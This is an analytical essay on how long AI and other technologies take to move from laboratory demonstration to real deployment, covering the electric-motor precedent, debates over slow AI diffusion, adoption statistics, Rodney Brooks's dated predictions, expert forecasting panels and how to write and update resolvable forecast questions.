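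The effect of regulation is easy to overestimate. Regulation slows robotaxis and medical devices and hardly affected chatbots, which is consistent with the delays in the table. But the regulator has cleared more than 900 radiology products, and hospitals have kept hiring radiologists.

A simpler cause of delay is that the technology doesn't work well enough yet. This accounts for much of the wait in translation and driving, where the first demonstrations covered only a small part of the job. Those two lags are mainly evidence that invention can be slow, and weaker evidence of how long people take to adopt something that works. The best-known precedent for adoption time is the electric motor.

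### The electric motor

Economists in the late 1980s were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even though computers were everywhere. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, looked for an explanation in the spread of electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!). It took about two more decades for electric motors to supply more than half of that power.

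In steam-powered factories, the engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines stood where the shafts could reach them. According to History News Network, owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one, with barely any gain. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them spread the factory over a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Workers could then start and stop their own machines, and they needed new training and different contracts.

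In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright date the resulting jump in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, about forty years after Edison's power station. They also warn against crediting the electric motor alone, because labour markets and management changed in the same period.

This precedent suggests that slow productivity growth doesn't prove a technology has failed. In an earlier version of the paper, David (1989) wrote that observers in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". That observation would have been correct, but observers who concluded from it that electricity had failed would have been badly wrong. David also cautioned that the parallel between dynamos and computers has many limitations if taken literally.

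### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives a careful summary of their essay, and the argument about speed runs roughly like this:

1. AI changes the economy when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. People take time to learn new tools, and organisations and laws take longer to change.
3. Where mistakes are costly, institutions wait for a safety record, which can grow only through use.
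4. Developers need feedback from use to improve their products, so slow adoption also slows innovation.
5. The largest economic effects will therefore take decades, even if models improve quickly.

For the third step, they examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a hospital program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. For the fourth step, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars also improved through practice, but each round had to happen on real roads at a safe scale, and the process took two decades.

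The quality of the latest model therefore shouldn't change anyone's view of the timetable very much. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, because they had never predicted that models would stop improving.

### Replies to it

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, replied for the group. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, when the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it buys a sepsis program, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anybody. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

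The 76% figure is hard to reconcile with the Medical Association's 12%, most likely because the surveys differed in their questions and in which doctors answered. Neither figure shows how often doctors used the tool. The fourfold rise among lawyers in a year may partly reflect a change in who answered or what counted as AI. Still, Alexander is right that a general tool, unlike an electric motor, can enter a profession without any institution deciding to buy it.

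He also disputes the fourth step. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may only reflect how much data current systems require. If future systems need less data, feedback from use matters less. The objection is fair in principle, but it depends on an improvement that hasn't happened yet in driving.

Alexander thinks adoption by most of the economy matters little. In his group's scenario, the important adopters are governments, armed forces and, above all, AI laboratories, which can use a new model as soon as it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to keep improving itself, but they expect outside bottlenecks to remain even then. Air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

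*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), by oliviahelens, is a later reply. Its main point about speed is that slow adoption reflects the institutions, not the technology they are adopting. The essay grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It therefore largely agrees with them about the next decade but disagrees about what follows.

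Its stronger objection is that electricity may be the wrong precedent, because earlier technologies helped people act on their thoughts, whereas AI does some of the thinking. A motor could not help its owner redesign the factory, but an AI model can draft the new procedures and write the software that connects it to the old system. That may shorten the lag, but the modest rise in software releases on GitHub suggests that people can still delay the later steps.

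### What the adoption figures show

The usual evidence for fast adoption is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a popular chart of user growth compares it with social networks, which are of little use until your friends join, and with Spotify, which at first required an invitation. They add that ChatGPT had reached only 200 million users a year later.

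That slowdown did not last, and it was a misleading forecast of how many people would use a chatbot. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, about a tenth of the world's population, less than three years after launch. The growth from the original 100 million is larger than it looks, because that figure was an outside estimate of monthly rather than weekly users.

Companies have moved more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, as measured by an unchanged question in the Census Bureau's survey. Economists often describe adoption with an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each year. Among these firms, the ratio rose from 0.22 to 0.28, equivalent to annual growth of 46%. If that continued, half of firms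 would be using AI in about three and a half years.

Electric motors went from 5% to 50% of factory power in 20 years, so the odds grew by about 16% a year. By this measure, AI use is growing two to three times as fast, allowing for rounding in the Census figures. But the comparison makes AI look better than it should, because the motor figures count the share of power, while the survey counts a firm as an AI user even if it uses AI for very little. The survey also gives a small bakery the same weight as a bank.

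Hours of use are a closer match for horsepower. An August 2024 survey, which both sides quote, found that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The researchers assumed that an hour with AI produces 25% more, and so estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. By August 2025, about 55% of adults used generative AI and it accounted for 5.7% of work hours, according to follow-up research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That share of hours is roughly the share of horsepower that electric motors provided in 1900.

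Alexander replies that time is a poor measure, since people spend only minutes a week on Amazon and it still changed shopping. He has a point about single decisions, where one good answer may be worth a week of work. But a tool that people use for 6% of their hours would have to make those hours extraordinarily productive to have a large effect on the whole economy. If it doubled output during those hours, total output would rise by about 6%.

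On current evidence, people try AI much faster than they tried most earlier technologies, and firms adopt it somewhat faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about reorganisation is still plausible, but it has hardly been tested, because ChatGPT is not yet four years old.

### Why old lags are an uncertain guide

Lists of famous lags between demonstration and use leave out the technologies that never reached use. Suppose ten technologies were first demonstrated convincingly thirty years ago. Five reached the market after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 years, and the other five never did. A historian who studies only the successes will report an average lag of 15 years, although the chance of reaching the market within 15 years was only 30%.

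Quick successes are also missing from the usual examples, though for a different reason. Few people write about the year between Copilot's preview and its sale, because nobody found the wait remarkable. It is therefore hard to know whether these examples make lags look too short or too long.

Recent cases also look quick because the slow ones haven't finished and so aren't counted. A technology first demonstrated in 2021 can't yet have a completed lag of more than five years. If half of that year's demonstrations will eventually take twenty years to reach use, a list made today can include only the other half. A plot of completed lags by demonstration date will therefore show them shrinking, even if the typical lag hasn't changed.

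The standard for success also changes. In 1995 a van was considered self-driving even though people worked its pedals, yet Waymo dates the first self-driving ride to 2015. For translation the standard fell, because a rough version was enough for readers on the web.

AI might shorten some of the later stages, but the others would still limit how soon a product comes into use. A product might need three years of engineering, one year for approval and two for customers to change their routines. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast, the total falls from six years to 3.3, and any further speed-up in engineering can save at most another 0.3. The total can fall below three years only if approval takes less time or customers change their routines faster. OpenAI has begun trying to help customers do this by sending engineers to work with companies such as the tractor maker John Deere, according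 to AI as Normal Technology.

### How to tell whether lags are shrinking

The cleanest test of whether deployment has become faster would compare whole groups of demonstrations. A researcher could take 100 systems shown at a robotics conference in 2016 and 100 from the same conference in 2022, and count how many in each group reached operational deployment within four years. This gives both groups the same amount of time and includes the systems that failed. A rise from 5 to 15 would be decent evidence of faster deployment, but a rise from 5 to 8 could easily be chance.

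The time between a technology's launches at successive sites helps show how long deployment takes, because the invention is already finished. Waymo opened in three cities in September 2026, six years after it opened in Phoenix, so the lag for each new city has become much shorter than the lag for the first.

In offices, a rapid rise in the share of work hours spent using AI would be stronger evidence of adoption than another hundred million account holders, especially in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences. In radiology, a good sign would be a hospital letting a program report ordinary scans without a radiologist, and an insurer agreeing to cover it.

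## How forecasters have handled deployment milestones

Anyone can check Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists because it had a deadline. Most forecasts about robots and AI lack a date, or describe the event so loosely that people could argue for years about whether it has happened. On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks tried to avoid both faults by publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to score them in public every January until 2050.

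### Brooks's dates

In most of his predictions, Brooks says either that an event will not happen before a given date ("no earlier than 2030") or that it will have happened by then ("by 2030"). A few predictions give both an earliest and a latest date. He labels events that he doesn't expect before 2050 "not in my lifetime".

For some machines, Brooks gave separate dates for the laboratory demonstration and the product. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. He expected an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. For self-driving cars, he left out demonstrations and wrote in 2018 that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", which means that someone has to be making money.

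He chose the dates with a rough rule about how much remains to be invented. If nobody has shown a technology working in a laboratory, it is a very long way off, even if physics allows it. If only prototypes exist, it is still a long way off. If versions already work at scale and the rest is gradual improvement, it may come fairly soon, unless nobody wants it. He also allowed extra time for adoption, even when there was no technical obstacle. For example, engineers defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, in 1996, and by 2010 the target for moving all traffic to it was 2012. In 2014 the old system still carried 99% of the traffic.

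In an interview with the writer Martin Ford, published in Luckbox magazine, Brooks put the gap between a laboratory demonstration and a practical product at 30 years. By that rule, a home robot first demonstrated in 2026 would reach customers around 2056. His predictions with specific dates give 2030 as the earliest an expensive one could arrive. That is consistent with the rule, but an investor planning for 2030 would make very different decisions from one planning for 2056. The lags in the previous section ranged from one year to 44.

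In mid-2026, Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* scored seven forecasts before their dates had arrived, because he thought the results were already clear. The table includes some of those forecasts and some older ones.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A widely agreed "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Right: large language models, in 2023 |
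| A laboratory robot carries a parcel from a van into a house | No earlier than 2025 | Right, and there is still no convincing demonstration |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Right, but the share in 2025 was under 8.5% |
| A motorway lane only for cars in driverless mode | No earlier than 2021 | Right, but by 2022 nobody seemed to be working on one |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | No earlier than 2022, by 2026 | First date right, second wrong |
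| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | First date safe, second in "grave danger" |

Brooks judges that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. That is fair, but a "no earlier than" date is a safe forecast, because it is correct if the event happens after that date or never happens. A sceptic who had written "no earlier than 2035" beside every item would have a nearly perfect score today but would have told readers very little. Of the 18 predictions about cars in Brooks's table, only one has a "by" date.

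Brooks's record is therefore strong evidence that the enthusiasts of 2018 expected too much too soon, but much weaker evidence that he can predict when technologies will arrive. He raised part of this problem himself in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), where he asked whether he deserved credit for saying that self-parking garages would take a while, given that nobody was building them.

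The choice of questions also matters, because a list made up mostly of overhyped ideas will make slow deployment look more common than it is. Brooks made no prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He admits he did not foresee this growth of 38% a year.

### One taxi forecast, three verdicts

Brooks's best-known possible miss is his prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early by his count. But people help the cars remotely, and Waymo sometimes chooses the pick-up or drop-off point. Brooks put the forecast in a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking it wrong.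 The category is for events that seem to have happened but depend on human help that the public was not expecting.

| What has to exist before 2032 for the forecast to fail | Verdict on the forecast |
|---|---|
| A taxi service with nobody at the wheel, with remote assistance allowed | Wrong by about eight years |
| The same service with no human help from a distance | Still standing |
| The first kind of service, run as a sustainable business | Unknown, because Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's profits |

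The 2018 entry doesn't mention remote staff. A year later, commenting on a related prediction, Brooks ruled out a human driver "in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely". Even that wouldn't settle the question, because Waymo's agents give advice and the car does the driving. The introduction to the predictions lends the third reading some support by mentioning sustainable businesses, but Brooks has not relied on that reading when scoring this prediction.

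Brooks's mid-2026 update makes the scoring harder to defend. Another of his forecasts holds that such services will not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He decided to count services with remote operators towards the 50, though not services with an employee in a front seat. This made the forecast easier to disprove, but he still expects it to hold. He is probably right, because Waymo operated in 14 cities in September 2026 and would need more than three times as many by the end of 2027. But if services with remote operators count towards the 50 cities, they should also count in a single city, and by that standard his forecast of 2032, which he left open, has failed.

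The scorecard's great merit is that he has kept the predictions and years of comments online, so outsiders can make this criticism, apply a different rule and get a different score. The first version is worth checking where possible, because later ones can differ from it. His 2018 post gives "no earlier than 2022" for the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops, while the later scorecards give 2021.

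### What the industry promised in 2017

Brooks also keeps a list of forecasts that car and technology executives had made by 2017, which he collected from a website that tracked them. In January 2026 he counted 20 forecasts, 18 of them due by the end of 2025. None had come true, even late. His 2022 version listed 23, with 17 due by 2021, and none had come true then either. He doesn't explain why the list has become shorter. One forecast was that Audi would reach full autonomy by 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) describes a consensus among carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms that self-driving cars would arrive by 2022 at the latest.

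Similar promises came both before and after these. General Motors told visitors to the 1939 World's Fair that autonomous vehicles would arrive by 1960, and repeated the promise at the 1964 fair. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that a million autonomous Tesla taxis would be on the road by the end of 2020. There were none by then, and in late November 2026 the Texas register listed fewer than 2,000.

If the 18 forecasts were independent, 18 misses would put the success rate of such forecasts below about 15%, with 95% confidence. But the executives were watching the same demonstrations and one another, so the misses are closer to one shared mistake than to 18 separate ones. The executives also had reasons to name early dates whatever they believed, because such dates attract investors and engineers. The tally uses Brooks's strict definition of self-driving, and under a looser one, a forecast that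 promised only a taxi service somewhere might count as correct.

The list is a good reason to discount an executive's launch date, but it doesn't show that the technology has failed. By the time Brooks made his latest count, Waymo was already giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week.

### A panel that forecasts robotaxi rides

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) avoids some of these arguments by asking for a number. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 AI researchers, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The panel also includes "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. One question is what percentage of American ride-hailing trips will be in autonomous vehicles of SAE level 4 or above in 2027 and in 2030.

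The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows how Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the institute's survey, forecast the share of ride-hailing trips made by level 4 self-driving vehicles. He began with the question's wording, checking what counts as ride-hailing and whether SAE International might redefine level 4 before 2030. He noticed that the starting figure, 0.27% of trips in the last quarter of 2024, covered only Waymo, and asked whether Tesla and others would publish enough data to settle the question. He then looked at growth and settled on a doubling every year. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had been wrong and considered why. Tesla might turn existing cars into robotaxis faster than he expected, or an accident might bring a regulatory backlash.

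| | Late 2024 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayland | 0.27% | 2.2% | 17.3% |
| Median expert | 0.27% | 7.3% | 20% |

Mayland's figures exactly match a share that starts at 0.27% and doubles every year, reaching 8 times that level after three years and 64 times after six. The experts' figures imply that the share triples every year until 2027 and then grows by 40% a year. The two forecasts for 2030 are close, so they differ mainly about the next year.

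Ride counts so far support Mayland's forecast. If 0.27% of trips corresponds to about 150,000 Waymo rides a week, roughly the company's level in late 2024, then 500,000 to 650,000 a week in 2026 is 0.9% to 1.2%, assuming the total number of trips hasn't changed. Doubling 0.27% twice gives about 1.1%. To reach the experts' forecast of 7.3%, robotaxis would have to average about 4 million rides a week throughout 2027. Tesla's growth could add rides, but Waymo has just lost access to freeways.

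This question measures adoption well, but it doesn't measure how much human help the cars need, whether anyone makes a profit, or how safe the rides are. Because SAE levels describe a system's design, a trip with a safety monitor in the car might count.

The same panel seems to have been too cautious about capability. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The panel's question covered the easier tiers, so AI has almost certainly passed 75% on those years earlier than the median expert expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that specialists and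 superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

One of the panel's other adoption questions is an exception to the pattern of experts expecting too little from laboratories and too much from the market. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours by 2030. FRI had shown the panel a starting value of 2%, which later research revised to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panel therefore thought it was predicting a ninefold rise, but the rise is closer to fourfold. Generative AI already assisted 5.7% of hours in August 2025, so this forecast may turn out too low. Forecasts about software that people can open in a browser probably need different corrections from forecasts about taxis that need depots.

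The panel also forecasts its own later opinions, such as whether panellists will describe progress in 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. These forecasts are easy to misread. A forecaster who expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" might give only a 2% chance that most of the panel will choose it, so her 25% is not the probability of a rapid scenario. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after a critic who writes as titotal explained an error of this general kind.

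The panel's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) also depends on its members agreeing that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, a median date of 2050. A system could meet that definition in a laboratory with no customers, but panellists would probably be slow to agree that it did if they couldn't use it.

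### Surveys, question sites and a scenario

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. The survey measures expected capability, and the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, but the word "occupation" may have made respondents think of employers, customers and laws anyway. The gap suggests that small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades.

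On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, a long-running question asks when developers will announce the first general AI system. The system must pass a long conversational test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The question concerns a demonstration, because a system that passed each test would count even if it were slow, unreliable and very expensive. A program that had taken over most office work would not count if it couldn't build the car.

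Some forecasting questions resolve according to one person's judgment. The prediction market *Robotaxi services will win double-digit market share in ride-hailing* was based on a forecast for 2025 by Forbes columnist Rob Toews, who predicted that this would happen in at least five major American cities. The market's creator promised to accept Toews's later decision, even if others disagreed. Traders therefore had to predict both the market share of robotaxis and how generously Toews would judge his own forecast.

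*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, describes a sequence of events, so no single question can test it. The AI Futures Project later graded it on several measures, including the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programming, and AI companies' revenue. Task length measures capability under test conditions. Coding speed-up measures usefulness in one kind of workplace, but it is hard to estimate, as METR's first trial showed. Revenue comes closest to measuring adoption, because customers have to pay. But it can include spending on pilots that will end, and it doesn't count the use of models that a laboratory keeps for its own staff.

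| Approach | Stage it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks's dated predictions | Demonstration, product and adoption, each with its own date | When a late event will finally happen; Brooks marks his own work |
| FRI's ride-hailing question | Adoption | Human help, safety and profit |
| AI Impacts' surveys | Capability | Whether anyone will build or buy the machines |
| Metaculus's general AI question | Demonstration | Cost, reliability and availability |
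| *AI 2027* and its grading | Capability, usefulness at work and revenue | Whether the gains reach the rest of the economy |

### Rewriting a vague question

Two people could agree on every fact in 2031 and still disagree about the answer to "Will household robots arrive by 2030?" Brooks mentions that one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so on one reading household robots arrived long ago. "Arrive" could mean appearing in a filmed demonstration, going on sale in a shop or being in a fifth of all homes. "By 2030" could mean by the first day of that year or by the last.

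The version below uses the tidying robot and allows the whole of 2030. The thresholds are only examples, and forecasters could choose others as long as they fix them beforehand.

| Stage | The question resolves "yes" if, before 1 January 2031: | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A robot puts away 15 objects in a home it has never entered, within an hour, in a single attempt announced in advance, with no teleoperation | Two observers with no stake in the maker, who scatter the objects themselves |
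| Pilot | At least 20 households unconnected with the maker use such a robot for eight weeks | The maker's report, which at least three households confirm |
| Operational deployment | Any household in a metropolitan area of a million people can rent or buy one, 1,000 households have paid for six months, no staff stand by, and teleoperation takes up under 1% of working time | Audited accounts and operating logs |
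| Adoption | 5% of US households used one in the past week | A national survey of at least 2,000 randomly chosen households |

A forecaster can now give four answers, for instance 90%, 85%, 20% and 1%. Writing them side by side exposes some mistakes, because a later stage should not be more likely than an earlier one. This is strictly true only if each question also resolves "yes" whenever a later one does. Otherwise, if a company skipped the judged demonstration and sold 10,000 robots, the first question could still resolve "no".

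The evidence column matters as much as the definition. If the maker keeps its logs secret, outsiders can't establish how often people steered the robot. The natural default in that case is to resolve the question "No", but then the forecast also depends on whether the company will publish. Companies do withhold this kind of data. Seven robotaxi developers refused to tell a senator how often their vehicles needed help.

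The detailed rules behind a question can decide a forecast. FRI's panel asked about the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Mayland read the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, and found that at least two years must pass after publication. A proof published in the autumn of 2026 could not count before the autumn of 2028, even if mathematicians accepted it sooner. He therefore cut his probability for 2027 to 2%, but left 40% for 2030.

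### How far a video should move a forecast

Once the question is fixed, a forecaster can work out how much a piece of news should change the forecast. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company plans to sell the tidying robot, and a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the robot will reach operational deployment, as defined in the table, by the end of 2030. The company then releases an impressive video.

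Suppose the forecaster estimates that a company that will succeed has a 90% chance of releasing such a video, and a company that will fail has a 60% chance. Out of 1,000 companies in this position, 200 will succeed, and 180 of those will release a video. Of the 800 that will fail, 480 will release one. So 180 of the 660 companies with videos will succeed, which is 27%.

Now suppose the news is an auditor's report on three months of paid service in 200 homes, with no remote operators, instead of the video. This falls well short of the deployment criterion, but few failing companies would get so far. If 50% of the eventual successes and 2% of the failures would have such a report by now, that makes 100 successes and 16 failures with a report, so the forecast rises to 86%.

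The general formula works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood if the company will succeed ÷ likelihood if it will fail)

The old odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The video multiplies them by 1.5 and the audited service by 25. The ratio of the likelihoods determines how much the forecast changes. A successful company was more likely to have a good video than an audited service (90% against 50%), but the video changed the forecast much less because failing companies make good videos too.

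The audit result depends heavily on the assumption that only 2% of failing companies could manage three such months. If the share were 10%, the forecast would rise only to 56%. Cruise ran a real service and still closed, so a careful forecaster would try several values for this share.

After a company's first video, further videos add little evidence, because the company had the same freedom to choose the best take each time. The tenth adds almost nothing to the first. Treating ten videos as independent, with each multiplying the odds by 1.5, would wrongly raise the forecast from 20% to 94%. The absence of any video is more informative. In the invented numbers, 20 future successes and 320 future failures have released no video, so the absence of one lowers the forecast to 6%.

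A video deserves more weight when a failing company would have trouble making it. Suppose a company announces one attempt in advance, streams it live from a stranger's home and lets a visitor scatter the toys. The chance of seeing a successful video might be 60% if the company is on track and 10% if it is failing, which would raise a 20% forecast to 60%. A video also matters more when the lack of such a demonstration was the main obstacle. Brooks says that his dates for home-robot products are in danger because no laboratory has shown a robot coping with the steps and mess of a real home. Figure's home trials came later but did not test stairs. An unedited film of a robot climbing a cluttered staircase would directly address his doubt.

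### Capability or deployment?

Some forecasters prefer to ignore products and predict only what AI can do. Their best reason is that AI can create risks and speed up research without having any customers. A model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous even if its developer never sells it, and a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one. A government that waited for sales figures would learn about either development too late.

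Deployment also changes for reasons unrelated to capability. California's freeway ban shrank Waymo's service overnight, although the cars could drive as well as before. Someone who judged the technology only by the size of the service would have concluded that it had got worse.

The opposing argument is that deployment is harder to fake than test results. A developer chooses which test scores to publish and can tune a model for a popular test. Tests also become less useful as models improve. FrontierMath's hardest tier can no longer distinguish the best models from one another, little more than a year after its launch. Paid rides, renewals and insurance claims are harder to stage, because strangers have to take part and somebody loses money when the system fails. They can still mislead if a company hides its remote workers or counts registered cars that sit idle, but fooling thousands of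 customers for a year takes more effort than fooling the viewers of a demonstration video.

Forecasting deployment also guards against confusing time scales. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people often hear about a result on one time scale and expect consequences on another. He estimates that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and that reshaping an economy takes over 50, whereas hype changes within months. His figure for software looks too high for chatbots, but the warning holds for anything that needs factories, depots or new laws.

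Forecasters should choose between laboratory and deployment milestones based on the decision the forecast will inform. An official responsible for computer security needs to know what the most capable model can do, regardless of who has access to it. A taxi driver deciding whether to retrain needs to know how many robotaxis will be working in her city, and she could learn little about that from a laboratory result.

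Forecasters who can ask more than one question should forecast both the demonstration and deployment, along with how the first changes the chance of the second. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance of a witnessed demonstration of the tidying robot by the end of 2028. If it happens, the chance of operational deployment by the end of 2030 is 30%, and if it doesn't, 5%. The overall chance of deployment is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, which is 20%. The forecaster then knows in advance how to update, raising the deployment forecast from 20% to 30% if the demonstration takes place and lowering it to 5% if 2028 ends without one.
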